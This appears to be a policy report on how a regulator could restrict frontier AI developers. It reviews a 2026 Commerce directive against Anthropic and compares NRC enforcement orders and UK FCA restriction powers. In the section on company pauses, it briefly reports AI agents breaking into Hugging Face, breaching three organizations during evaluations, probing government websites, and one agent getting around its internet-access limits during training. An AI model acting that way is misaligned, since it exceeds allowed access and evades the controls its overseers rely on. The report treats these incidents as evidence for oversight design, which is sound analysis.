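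President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, on voluntary access to new models, on June 2, ten days before the directive. Section 3 of the order creates the voluntary framework and states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, but that statement refers only to "this section". Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for language against mandatory licensing, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

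The promise means only that officials cannot cite section 3 as their authority for a licensing scheme. They can still use powers they already have, because section 5, as printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), expressly preserves agencies' existing legal authority. The June directive therefore did not violate the order, whatever its problems under export law.

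As a statement of policy, though, the order gave developers reason to expect that they could release a model without permission. Less than two weeks later, that expectation looked unreliable. Lutnick described the outcome as a kind of permission, writing in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

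The order gave agencies until August 1 to design the framework and a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which ones it covers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned in July that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. Declining would be a considerable risk after what happened to Anthropic. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it.

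In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) found two continuing weaknesses. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, without any outside check, and there are no public criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access. The paper proposes using federally funded research centers as independent assessors and having the government's standards institute publish the partner criteria. Some secrecy about the tests may be unavoidable, since a detailed public account could help attackers, but it is much harder to see why the qualifications for partners should be secret.

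### The government's reasons and the critics' objections

Officials have given several reasons for the June directive. In his letter, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain or use the models. A senior official told Fox Business that the cause was Anthropic's "recklessness", saying the company had not taken seriously enough a request to fix the problem. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had ever refused to fix anything. Another official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security apparatus.

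Each of these reasons implies a different way for the restriction to end. A new classifier can deal with a jailbreak, and promises of cooperation may repair a lack of trust, but no developer can harden the government's computers. Anthropic had to negotiate to find out what would satisfy the department. Lutnick's later comments suggest that cooperation mattered a lot. In a September 2 interview, he said, "They've done what we asked" (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026).

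Four House members, two from each party, had asked for clearer answers while the models were still offline. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked which technical evaluations supported the directive, whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem. They also asked what the criteria were for lifting the restriction and who would decide. Of the four, Jay Obernolte went on to sponsor the FRONTIER Act and Ted Lieu the AI Kill Switch Act.

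Several critics accept that the government needs some power of this kind. Transformer says truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls the directive arbitrary because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold. Anthropic itself wants officials to be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Some observers also suspected that the directive was retaliation for the company's earlier dispute with the military. Published standards would have made that suspicion easier to test.

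The best defense of the directive is its speed, because if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared, waiting for a hearing could have given attackers weeks to use it. But urgency justifies acting first only if an explanation and a review follow. Over the next 18 days, the department had time to publish its evidence, state what Anthropic had to do, and get an independent review of the decision.

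### The companies' own pauses

The restrictions that followed over the summer were self-imposed. The break-in at Hugging Face took place on July 11–13, and by July 20 OpenAI had found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

OpenAI began with partial pauses. On August 7, it halted only the internal work on its forthcoming model, Astra, that did not meet strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On August 18, it announced that it had also stopped some reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The pause lasted two weeks and covered deployment-focused training of its latest models, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI kept its largest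 planned run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations. A month later, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

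OpenAI's broadest pause came in September, after an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access. The company stopped that run and paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Tool use means letting a model operate other software, such as a web browser. The Associated Press linked the decision to earlier incidents in which agents had probed government websites, and reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

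A regulator could limit a license condition the way these companies limited their pauses. The condition could cover one type of training, access to outside tools, or a company's most capable models, and leave the rest of the business running. The companies' terms for restarting would be much less useful to copy. OpenAI's September standard depends on the company's own confidence, so OpenAI decides both which safeguards it needs and whether they are good enough. A regulator would have to name the safeguards in its order and send someone from outside the company to check them.

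## How the US nuclear regulator changes a reactor's license after a violation

The NRC has long had a settled procedure for changing one company's terms, with written reasons and a right to a hearing. The Commerce Department had no such procedure in June 2026. Under federal regulations at 10 CFR 2.202, the NRC can modify, suspend or revoke a license, or order a company to stop a practice. Since 1991, it has also been able to issue orders to people who hold no license, such as a plant's employees, after deliberate misconduct.

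### From the inspection to the order

A case usually starts when an inspector finds something wrong at a plant. If someone may have broken a rule on purpose, the NRC's Office of Investigations looks into that separately.

NRC staff then assess how serious the violation is by considering the harm it caused or could have caused, whether it hindered the agency's oversight, and whether it was willful. They place some violations on a scale of four severity levels, with Level I the worst. Since 2000, they have instead rated most findings at operating reactors on a color scale, from green for very low safety significance to red for high. A false report to an inspector goes on the severity scale because it mainly harms the agency's ability to trust what the company tells it.

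Before deciding a serious case, the NRC normally offers the company a conference, where the company can dispute the facts, argue about how serious they are, and describe what it has already fixed. In some cases the company can choose mediation instead. The NRC then decides whether to issue a notice of violation, a fine, an order, or some combination.

A company that receives an order normally has 20 days to answer it and request a hearing. An Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a panel of administrative judges within the NRC, holds the hearing. The losing side can ask the agency's commissioners to review the decision, and the company can then go to a federal court of appeals. Once the terms are final, inspectors check that the company complies with them, and a senior official can relax or lift them.

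Changing a license after a violation can take nearly two years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's order *In the Matter of U.S. Department of Commerce* (2010) followed a plutonium spill on June 9, 2008, at a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) laboratory in Boulder, Colorado. Inspectors arrived two days later, but the commission did not send NIST its findings until November 2009. The two sides met with a mediator in January 2010, and the commission issued the order in March, 21 months after the spill. A frontier developer could train and release several models in that time.

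### What goes into an order

When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues an order under section 2.202, it must allege the violations, hazardous conditions or other facts that justify the order, specify the action it proposes, and tell the recipient about the right to a hearing. The NRC's *Order Modifying License (Effective Immediately)*, a template for orders to reactor operators, arranges this information in five parts.

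Part I of the order identifies the license and the plant, and part II gives the facts, with dates. In part III, the official signing the order explains why those facts justify a change and states that he or she lacks "reasonable assurance" that the plant can operate safely and within the rules. For the order to take effect immediately, the official must also find that public health, safety and interest require it. Part IV lists the new terms. Part V explains how to respond. Unless the company consents to the order, it must admit or deny each allegation under oath. The company and anyone else the order adversely affects may request a hearing. If nobody requests one by the deadline, the terms become final.

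An AI regulator could use the same layout. Suppose inspectors found that contractors had copied a model's weights onto personal computers. Part II would give the dates and the number of copies, part III would explain why the regulator no longer trusted the company's access controls, and part IV might bar contractors from the weights until the company installed new controls. A judge could then check each term against the facts. If part IV also banned large training runs, the company could point out that nothing in part II concerned the size of its models. In June 2026, Anthropic had no comparable document on which to base such an argument.

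The template is weaker on how an order ends. The regional administrator may relax or rescind any term if the company shows "good cause", which leaves the decision almost entirely to the agency. Some orders are more precise. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Confirmatory Order Modifying License to Require Backup Power* (2006) required the Indian Point plant near New York City to install backup power for its emergency sirens and to report its test results. Both sides could tell whether the plant had passed, because the reporting duty continued until three tests in a row achieved a 97% success rate overall, with no county's failure rate above 10%.

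### Imposed orders, confirmatory orders and action letters

The NRC can impose new terms on a company or get it to agree to them. It records agreed terms in a binding confirmatory order or a non-binding confirmatory action letter. It has used such orders and letters to limit a plant's power output, as at Maine Yankee and San Onofre.

| Instrument | Who sets the terms | Who can request a hearing | What happens if the company breaks them |
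|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed order | The NRC | The company, and others whom the order adversely affects | A fine, prosecution if the breach is willful, or a stricter order |
| Confirmatory order | The NRC and the company, sometimes through a mediator | Others whom the order adversely affects; the company waives its right | The same as for an imposed order |
| Confirmatory action letter | The company makes commitments and the NRC records them | Normally nobody | No penalty for the broken promise itself, but the NRC can issue an order |

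A confirmatory order is as binding as an imposed one. In the letter accompanying the Indian Point order, the NRC warned that anyone who willfully violated the order would face criminal prosecution, and that a violation could also bring a fine. Indian Point had not broken any rule, but Congress had required backup power for sirens at plants in very densely populated areas, and the NRC used the order to write that requirement into the plant's license.

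An action letter works because the company knows the NRC can take stronger action if it breaks its promise. Breaking the promise is not in itself illegal, but the NRC can make the same commitment mandatory by issuing an order. It can also penalize false statements about the company's progress and any violation of an existing rule that comes to light. The letter's advantage is speed, since the agency can send one as soon as the company agrees. An AI regulator that could not credibly threaten to issue orders would get much less from such letters. It would be in roughly the same position as officials who now rely on developers' voluntary commitments.

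The NRC also makes concessions to reach an agreement. In the NIST settlement, it identified ten apparent violations but agreed not to assign them severity levels, characterize them further as violations, or count the case against NIST when calculating future penalties. NIST paid $10,000. In return for its concessions, the NRC got a detailed repair program without a contested hearing. The program included an outside consultant whose selection criteria and assessment plan needed NRC approval.

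That was probably a reasonable trade in an old industry with detailed rules, but it would be a worse one in the first years of AI licensing, when other developers would rely on early cases to learn what counts as a breach. An AI regulator could negotiate the remedy with a developer and still insist on publishing its findings.

### Davis-Besse

The NRC considered issuing an order at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant near Toledo, Ohio, operated by a subsidiary of the power company FirstEnergy, but decided against it. The agency later used a letter and then an order.

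In August 2001, the NRC asked operators of reactors like Davis-Besse to look for cracks in the metal nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. It wanted the most vulnerable plants inspected by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which operated Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for its planned refueling shutdown in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant by December 31, but the agency compromised and let it run until February 16, 2002.

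In early March, workers repairing one of the nozzles found that boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the lid. The acid had gone through roughly six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the reactor's high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the plant would have had to rely on its emergency systems to keep the fuel cool.

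The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown was a major reason for the decision to wait. Richard Meserve, then the agency's chairman, disputed this. The NRC had also relied on information from the company that turned out to be false. But the inspector general's criticism would apply more strongly to AI, where a few months' delay could cost a developer far more than an early refueling shutdown would have cost FirstEnergy, and officials would be under great pressure to accept a compromise.

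On March 13, 2002, the NRC sent FirstEnergy a confirmatory action letter. The plant was already shut down, and the letter held FirstEnergy to its agreement to preserve the damaged parts, determine the cause and extent of the damage, and get the agency's approval before restarting the reactor.

The shutdown lasted two years. FirstEnergy replaced the lid, but inspectors also found deeper problems, including managers who had put production ahead of safety and a repair system that had left obvious warning signs unresolved. On March 8, 2004, the NRC approved the restart and issued a confirmatory order. The order required annual outside assessments for five years, covering operations, engineering, the system for finding and fixing problems, and safety culture, meaning how seriously staff and managers treated safety. FirstEnergy also had to shut the reactor down partway through its next fuel cycle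 to inspect it for new leaks. In 2005, the NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million.

The switch from a letter to an order made sense because the NRC was about to lose much of its leverage. While the plant was shut, FirstEnergy needed the agency's approval to earn any money from it, so a letter was enough. After the restart, the company would have had much less reason to keep a voluntary commitment to pay for five years of outside scrutiny. Regulators lose leverage in a similar way when an AI developer releases a model, so officials who want testing to continue after release should make it binding before they approve the release.

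Inspectors could test the new lid, but they could not tell from a single inspection whether managers would listen to the next engineer who reported a leak. The order therefore also required annual assessments, which let the NRC watch for a relapse without keeping the plant shut.

### Nuclear Fuel Services

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *In the Matter of Nuclear Fuel Services, Inc., Erwin, TN* (2010) describes how the company, which operates a fuel plant in Tennessee, misled the agency about its fire dampers, devices that stop fire from spreading through ventilation ducts. In November 2008, the company wrote that all the dampers covered by one procedure had passed inspection, but staff had not inspected 12 of them, including three that the plant's safety case relied on. When an inspector tried to verify the claim in August 2009, a safety specialist produced a document that was also false.

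The NRC opened an investigation in October 2009 and concluded that the specialist had acted willfully. It wrote to the company in July 2010, offering the normal enforcement process or mediation. The company chose mediation, the two sides reached a deal on October 4, and the agency issued a confirmatory order on November 16. The NRC agreed not to seek a fine.

The terms covered much more than fire dampers. Within six months, a group from outside the safety department had to assess whether the company now gave the NRC accurate information. Within a year, the company had to check whether each of its fixes had worked and correct any that had not. It also had to commission independent assessments of its safety culture by June 2013 and at least every two years after that, and send the results to the NRC. The assessments would continue until the agency concluded that the improvements "were fully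 effective".

Regulators of complex technology depend on what companies tell them, so it is reasonable for an order to go beyond the immediate fault when that fault is a false report. An AI regulator that caught a developer misreporting one test would have good reason to doubt the developer's other tests. But the order doesn't define a "fully effective" safety culture, so the company could not know in advance when its obligations would end.

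The order also replaced an earlier one from February 2007, so Nuclear Fuel Services was already under a confirmatory order when its employee gave the NRC both false reports. The NRC responded with another, more detailed order and no fine. That might have been the quickest way to get repairs, but a company in that position could easily conclude that the next breach would also end in a negotiation.

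### Immediate effect and the burden of proof

The NRC can make an order effective immediately for safety reasons or because the violation was willful, and a request for a hearing does not suspend such an order. The Administrative Procedure Act permits this.

The recipient can make a separate, faster challenge to the order's immediate effect alone. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015), a rule that clarified section 2.202, the recipient must start the challenge and submit evidence that the order is based on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". NRC staff must then persuade the presiding officer that adequate evidence supports both the order and the need for it to apply at once.

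"Adequate evidence" is a low standard. The evidence must be reliable and substantial, but it need not outweigh the evidence on the other side. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Revisions to Procedures to Issue Orders* (1990), which proposed the test, compared it to probable cause, which police need to make an arrest. A sworn statement from an agency official could be enough, even if the official had no first-hand knowledge. The presiding officer would draw any inferences in favor of the agency's staff.

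The presiding officer generally has to decide within 15 days. The 2015 rule allows the officer to hear live witnesses, but neither side can use subpoenas or demand documents from the other. A ruling against the recipient is final on the question of immediate effect, while a ruling in the recipient's favor goes to the commissioners, and the order stays in force until they decide otherwise.

The FRONTIER Act uses the same phrase for hearings on the Commerce Department's provisional orders. If officials and courts gave it the same meaning, the Secretary could keep a model restricted for up to 45 days without showing that the danger was more likely than not. That standard seems defensible for a short emergency order but would be a poor one for a cap meant to last for years. The NRC itself uses it only for the preliminary question of whether an order takes effect immediately.

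David Geisen's case shows how much can depend on that preliminary question. In January 2006, the NRC barred Geisen, who had worked at Davis-Besse, from the nuclear industry for five years, effective immediately, for his part in giving the agency information he allegedly knew was false. He never challenged the order's immediate effect. In August 2009, after more than three and a half years of the ban had passed, a licensing board found that the staff had not proved he knew the information was false, and it set the order aside. The commissioners upheld that decision in 2010.

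A federal jury had meanwhile convicted Geisen over the same submissions, and an appeals court upheld the verdict. The jury could convict him for deliberately avoiding the truth, but the NRC's rule required actual knowledge, so the agency could not simply rely on the conviction. The NRC considered widening its rule to include deliberate ignorance but dropped the idea in 2015, partly because staff would have found the wider rule hard to apply.

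Two industry groups asked the NRC during that rulemaking to issue immediate orders less often, give recipients all its evidence, and stop treating willfulness alone as sufficient grounds for an immediate order. The agency declined, mostly because the changes went beyond what it had proposed. The request about willfulness has merit. A deliberate violation may deserve a severe response, but if it poses no continuing danger, there seems to be little reason not to hold a hearing first. An AI statute could let orders take effect immediately only where delay would be dangerous, and treat willfulness as evidence of that danger.

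A frontier developer would need a fast way to challenge an order even more than a reactor operator does. A developer could probably recover from a mistaken 15-day halt, though it would be expensive. A halt of several months while lawyers argued the full case could decide which company released the next leading model.

### Why outsiders cannot ask for stricter terms

People other than the company can also request a hearing on an order, but they can't use it to argue that the terms are too weak. The orders to Indian Point and Nuclear Fuel Services both limit any hearing to whether the order "should be sustained".

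The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., approved this limit in *Bellotti v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1983). The NRC had ordered Boston Edison to improve its management of the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts. Francis Bellotti, the state's attorney general, wanted to take part in the proceeding to argue for stronger measures. The NRC refused, and the court upheld the refusal by two votes to one, with Judge J. Skelly Wright dissenting. Judge Robert Bork wrote for the majority that the agency could define the scope of its own proceeding, and that a person who wanted stronger measures was not adversely affected by the order, since the plant would be no safer without it.

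Outsiders can still petition the NRC under another rule, 10 CFR 2.206, to take further action against a company. But the agency can refuse, and courts rarely review its decision.

The practical case for the limit is that it protects settlements. FirstEnergy might not have agreed to five years of assessments if its agreement had opened everything else at Davis-Besse to a public hearing. Regulators could also hesitate to issue a modest order if it exposed them to months of litigation over why they had not demanded more.

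A hearing can confirm or weaken an order's terms, but outsiders cannot use it to strengthen them. This matters most for confirmatory orders, because the company and the agency have already agreed to the terms and neither has a reason to ask whether they are too lenient. Under similar rules for AI, a business that lost access to a model might be able to show that an order harmed it, while people worried about a cyberattack using that model would have nobody to represent them in the hearing.

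An AI statute could reduce this problem by requiring the regulator to publish a proposed settlement for a short comment period and respond to serious objections before making it final, except in emergencies. This would let critics object without giving each of them a trial, and it would add a few weeks to cases like that of Nuclear Fuel Services, which had already taken more than a year.

### The rewrite of the NRC's rules since 2025

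In Executive Order 14300, signed on May 23, 2025, President Trump told the NRC to rewrite its regulations and speed up reactor licensing. The first changes took effect on November 26, 2025, and repealed a limited number of provisions on hearings, claims against the government and confidential information, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025). In April 2026, the NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) changed the hearings that the law requires for some license applications even when nobody objects.

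The largest change came on November 3, 2026, when the NRC published a rule setting firm schedules for contested hearings. It covers proceedings the agency announces on or after December 3. According to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), most of the licensing cases it covers should finish in about 11 to 13.5 months, and the simplest in under six. The new schedules do not apply to enforcement cases, and the rule does not change the standing requirements, which determine who may bring a challenge.

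Neither law-firm account reports any change to section 2.202, so the grounds for an order, the 20-day response period and the test for immediate effect appear to be unchanged. *Bellotti* also appears to stand, because the agency cannot repeal a court decision. Some of the new rule's smaller changes could still affect enforcement cases. For example, challengers must now identify the legal requirement behind each objection. This could apply to outsiders who want a hearing on an enforcement order, because NRC orders already direct them to the agency's general rules on hearing requests.

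The rewrite may have a greater effect on how often the NRC uses its powers. Mondaq's *Reforming The Nuclear Regulatory Commission* reports that Executive Order 14300 also calls for an inspection program with more focus on "credible, realistic risks" and lighter security burdens, and for a reorganization that puts staff and money mainly into licensing new reactors. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reports that the agency has since proposed an overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules. If inspectors check less, or record fewer of the faults they see, the NRC will issue fewer orders even though section 2.202 stays the same.

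## How the UK financial regulator restricts an authorised firm

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises UK financial firms, can restrict a firm within weeks of becoming worried about it, without having to show that the firm broke a rule. It seldom has to impose the restriction, because most firms agree to apply for it themselves. An AI regulator would find this speed attractive, but it leaves firms heavily dependent on officials' judgment.

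### Permissions and requirements

A financial firm needs permission for each regulated activity it carries on, such as giving investment advice or dealing in investments. Section 55J of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* lets the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) cancel this permission or vary it, for instance by removing an activity. When the FCA varies a permission, it can add any limit it could have put in a new one, such as a cap on the number of customers. Section 55L lets the FCA order a firm to do something, or to stop doing it, without changing the firm's list of permitted activities.

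The FCA's *Variation and cancellation of permission and imposition of requirements*, a handbook chapter last updated in June 2025, gives examples of such requirements, including bans on taking new business or holding clients' money and a freeze on the firm's own assets. For an AI developer, the equivalent of a section 55J variation might be to remove large training runs from the activities its license covers. The equivalent of a section 55L requirement might be to let training continue but order stricter control over who can copy the weights.

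The FCA sometimes keeps a permission in force when it could cancel it, because cancellation ends the firm's authorization and the FCA may still want to supervise an orderly closure or use its disciplinary powers. An AI regulator would have even more reason not to revoke a license, because the developer would still have its models afterwards.

### What the FCA has to find

The FCA can use either power on any of three main grounds. The first is that a firm is failing, or is likely to fail, the threshold conditions, the minimum standards for staying authorized. A firm must have enough money and other resources for its business, be "fit and proper" to run it, and have a suitable business model. It must also be organized so that the FCA can supervise it effectively. Because likely failure is enough, the FCA can act before anything has gone wrong.

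The second ground is that a firm has gone at least 12 months without carrying on an activity it has permission for. This matters because customers can take an unused permission as a sign that the FCA oversees everything the firm sells.

The third ground is that acting is "desirable" to advance one of the FCA's operational objectives, which include protecting consumers and the integrity of the financial system. This makes the power very broad. In one case, the FCA wanted to use section 55L to make the investment firm BlueCrest Capital Management pay redress. The Upper Tribunal, a court that hears challenges to FCA decisions, held in 2023 that the FCA first had to establish loss, causation, a breach of duty and a right to sue, as it must for an industry-wide redress scheme. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in October 2024 and ruled that section 55L required none of the four, as BCLP's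 *In Testing Times* explains.

Law firms drew similar conclusions from the ruling. Linklaters' *Significant Court of Appeal judgment on FCA's redress powers* calls the statutory threshold for using section 55L relatively low, and Hogan Lovells warned that the FCA now has extremely broad discretion.

The FCA's own guidance narrows that discretion somewhat. Officials should keep a restriction proportionate to its purpose, and they consider how serious the risk is, whether the firm found and reported the problem itself, and how the restriction would affect its business and customers. But the FCA can rewrite this guidance. A similarly broad ground for restrictions would help an AI regulator deal with dangers that the law's drafters did not foresee. It would also let officials restrict a developer for reasons as unclear as those behind the June 2026 directive against Anthropic, so an AI statute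 should probably include these limiting factors.

### From the first notice to the tribunal

When the FCA restricts a firm on its own initiative, it must follow section 55Y, *Exercise of own-initiative power*. It first gives the firm a written notice, called a first supervisory notice. In it, the FCA must describe the restriction, give its reasons and state when the restriction takes effect. It must also tell the firm how long it has to respond and that it can take the matter to the Upper Tribunal.

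If the notice gives no date, the restriction takes effect only when the matter is no longer open to review. The FCA can make the restriction take effect immediately, or on a set date, only if it "reasonably considers" this necessary given its ground for acting. According to the FCA, urgent cases are likely to involve a risk of significant losses to consumers, exposure to financial crime, misleading information from the firm, or serious trouble within the firm or among its owners. A firm can therefore delay a less urgent restriction until its challenge ends, which gives officials some incentive to treat cases as urgent.

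The firm can then argue that the restriction is unjustified or too severe. After considering its arguments, the FCA issues a second notice confirming, withdrawing or replacing the restriction. If the FCA replaces it, it must give fresh reasons and let the firm respond again. The firm can also go to the tribunal within 28 days of the first notice, without first going through this process, and it gets another opportunity to do so if the FCA confirms the restriction.

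FCA staff decide whether to impose a restriction, under what the agency calls executive procedures, but a contested disciplinary case can go to the Regulatory Decisions Committee, a separate body within the FCA. A restricted firm addresses its objections to the same decision-maker who issued the notice. The NRC, by contrast, gives a reactor operator a hearing before a panel of administrative judges.

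A British firm can go to an independent court from the first day, whereas an AI developer under the FRONTIER Act would have to wait for a final order before bringing most challenges to court.

Firms rarely use these rights. According to the FCA's *Enforcement data* for the year to March 2026, three firms made written representations about a first supervisory notice, and the FCA then issued two second notices. Nobody challenged a notice at the tribunal or asked it to suspend one. The FCA may have chosen its cases well, or the firms may have lacked the money to challenge a notice while they could not trade.

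### Restrictions that firms request

A firm can also apply under section 55L for the FCA to impose a requirement on it, which the FCA calls a voluntary requirement, or VREQ. A VREQ is binding once imposed, and the FCA has fined Starling Bank, Monzo and CB Payments for breaching theirs.

Voluntary requirements greatly outnumber imposed ones. The FCA recorded 321 in the year to March 2026, compared with 12 cases in which it imposed requirements without the firm's agreement. Its enforcement specialists help with only some of the voluntary cases, but the figures for those cases go back further. The specialists supported 106 voluntary outcomes of all kinds in 2023/24, when the FCA took own-initiative action 25 times, according to Macfarlanes. In 2025/26, they supported 124 voluntary outcomes, and the FCA took own-initiative action 13 times.

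Simon Morris, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Global Relay in 2026 that early interventions of both kinds now take precedence over disciplinary action.

In one recent case, an independent review found that a firm was doing too little to check its customers and monitor their transactions. The firm agreed to a VREQ that stopped it from taking new customers while it improved its controls, and existing customers kept their accounts. An AI developer with poor monitoring for misuse could similarly agree to stop taking new business customers.

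A firm that applies for a voluntary restriction can negotiate the wording and start date, and prepare its staff and customers, whereas an imposed restriction may take effect the day the notice arrives. The firm also avoids much of the bad publicity. The FCA usually publishes supervisory notices, sometimes with a press release, and generally expects to keep them on its website for at least six years. A voluntary restriction comes with no supervisory notice explaining what went wrong. It normally appears on the Financial Services Register, the public record of firms and their permissions, but the FCA sometimes leaves it off.

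The choice is not very free, however, because the firm knows that if it refuses, the FCA can impose similar terms on broad grounds, with immediate effect and a public explanation. A firm that applies also gives up the protections of section 55Y, including the rights to written reasons and a second decision, because that section covers only restrictions that the FCA imposes on its own initiative.

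Having a requirement lifted can be slow. Under the FCA's *Applications for variation of permission and/or imposition, variation or cancellation of requirements*, the firm must apply, and the FCA has six months to decide once the application is complete. It may ask for reports from outsiders such as the firm's auditors. If the change is significant, such as letting the firm hold clients' money again, the firm may have to complete parts of the application for a new permission.

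Some firms may be better off with an imposed requirement because, as the FCA notes, it can help a firm take steps that its legal obligations to others would otherwise make difficult. For example, an AI developer that had promised business customers uninterrupted service might welcome an order it could show them if it had to interrupt that service.

Voluntary requirements would suit an AI regulator with few staff, because a developer that has agreed to the terms has less reason to fight them. But like the NRC's action letters, they would work only if the regulator could also impose terms without the developer's agreement.

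### Binance Markets Limited

In June 2021, the FCA barred Binance Markets Limited, the UK arm of the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, from all regulated business. The firm had held its permission since 2018, at first under a different name, and the Binance group had bought it in May 2020. Since June 30, 2020, it had been under a voluntary requirement not to market itself as an FCA-regulated platform for trading cryptocurrencies. FCA supervisors had worried that its advertising wrongly implied it was authorized to offer them, and the firm corrected the advertising.

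The more serious dispute was about information. In October 2020, the FCA banned the sale to UK retail customers of crypto derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of a cryptocurrency. It later found what looked like such products on binance.com, and apparently nothing prevented British customers from buying them. In April and May 2021, it sent the firm two formal demands for information about the group's structure and the company behind the website. The firm did not identify that company and told the FCA that some of the questions were neither appropriate nor relevant.

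The second set of answers arrived on May 25. A month later, the FCA imposed five requirements under section 55L in its *First Supervisory Notice* (2021). Effective immediately, the firm could not carry on any regulated activity without the FCA's written consent. By June 30, it had to remove its advertising, post a prescribed statement on binance.com and Binance's apps, and confirm in writing that it had done both. It also had to preserve all its records on UK consumers and store them in the country, where the FCA could get them promptly.

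The FCA relied on all three grounds. The firm had admitted that it had not carried on any regulated activity since the takeover. The FCA also thought that consumers needed protection from the group's complex, high-risk products, and concluded that the firm was "not capable of being effectively supervised". CoinDesk (2021) reported that the notice became public on August 25.

The firm's incomplete answers were enough to show that the FCA could not supervise it properly, so the FCA did not have to prove that anyone had lost money. An AI law could contain a similar condition. A developer that refused to say which of its affiliates had trained a model, or where it kept the weights, would then risk a restriction even if inspectors had not found a dangerous capability. The FCA issued its order ten weeks after its first demand, while the NRC's more complicated NIST case took 21 months.

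The order had much less effect on the exchange itself. A Binance spokesman told Fortune (2021) that the FCA had restricted the UK firm's permissions without removing them, and the group said it had not yet launched its UK business. Other Binance companies ran binance.com. In a statement that the FCA made it post there, the UK firm told users that their arrangements with the site had not changed.

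The publicity seems to have had more effect. Barclays, NatWest, HSBC and other large banks blocked customers' payments to Binance after the FCA's warning, according to Forkast. AI developers depend on cloud providers and business customers, who might react similarly to a published order. A regulator should allow for this when deciding how severe to make its terms, because it can't control how far other companies will go.

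Much of the difficulty arose because the FCA had authorized only a small subsidiary. UK law lets the FCA base a requirement on a firm's relationship with its group, according to the statutory text in Better Regulation's legal database. The FCA used the subsidiary to get its statement onto the group's website, but it could not use the subsidiary's permission to regulate the whole exchange. An AI regulator would have the same problem if it licensed a developer's local sales office while a foreign parent trained the models and held the weights.

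The UK firm complied with every requirement, according to the FCA's *Consumer warning on Binance Markets Limited and the Binance Group*. The ban nevertheless stayed in force until the firm asked to give up its permissions. The FCA cancelled them on May 30, 2023, 23 months after it imposed the requirements. The order had no expiry date and set no criteria for lifting it. Providing the missing information was an obvious first step, but the firm could not tell from the order whether that would be enough.

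### Nvayo's challenge in the Upper Tribunal

Nvayo, a company that issued electronic money and prepaid cards, tried to get an immediate restriction suspended. In May 2023, US authorities arrested its owner, Christopher Scanlon, on charges of conspiring to control an unlicensed money transmitting business. The FCA restricted Nvayo in August and again in November, after officials reviewed ten client files and found all of them inadequate. Nvayo could not take new business or dispose of its own assets without consent. It could pay money to an existing customer only if an independent expert was satisfied with that customer's file.

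Nvayo asked the Upper Tribunal to suspend these terms until a full hearing, but Judge Swami Raghavan refused in *Nvayo Limited v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2024). Nvayo had argued that the terms were disproportionate because it had quickly removed Scanlon from management, he was about to sell his stake, and the US charges were unproven. It also argued that it had improved its weak customer checks enough to remove any significant risk.

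The tribunal considers a request to suspend a restriction in three stages. It first asks whether there is a case to answer, without deciding who is right. The firm must then show that a suspension would not harm the people the restriction protects. Damage to the firm does not count at this stage, even if the restriction has deprived the firm's owner of a livelihood. If the firm succeeds, the tribunal weighs all the circumstances and may still refuse.

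Nvayo's barrister argued that it would be deeply unfair if the restrictions bankrupted the company before the full hearing. Judge Raghavan saw no presumption that a restricted firm should be able to trade as normal, and wrote that if the rule contained any presumption, it was that the restrictions would remain. He noted that firms have some protection because the tribunal forms its own view of the danger and need not accept the FCA's. The risk must also be significant and exceed the normal risk from a firm that broadly follows the rules.

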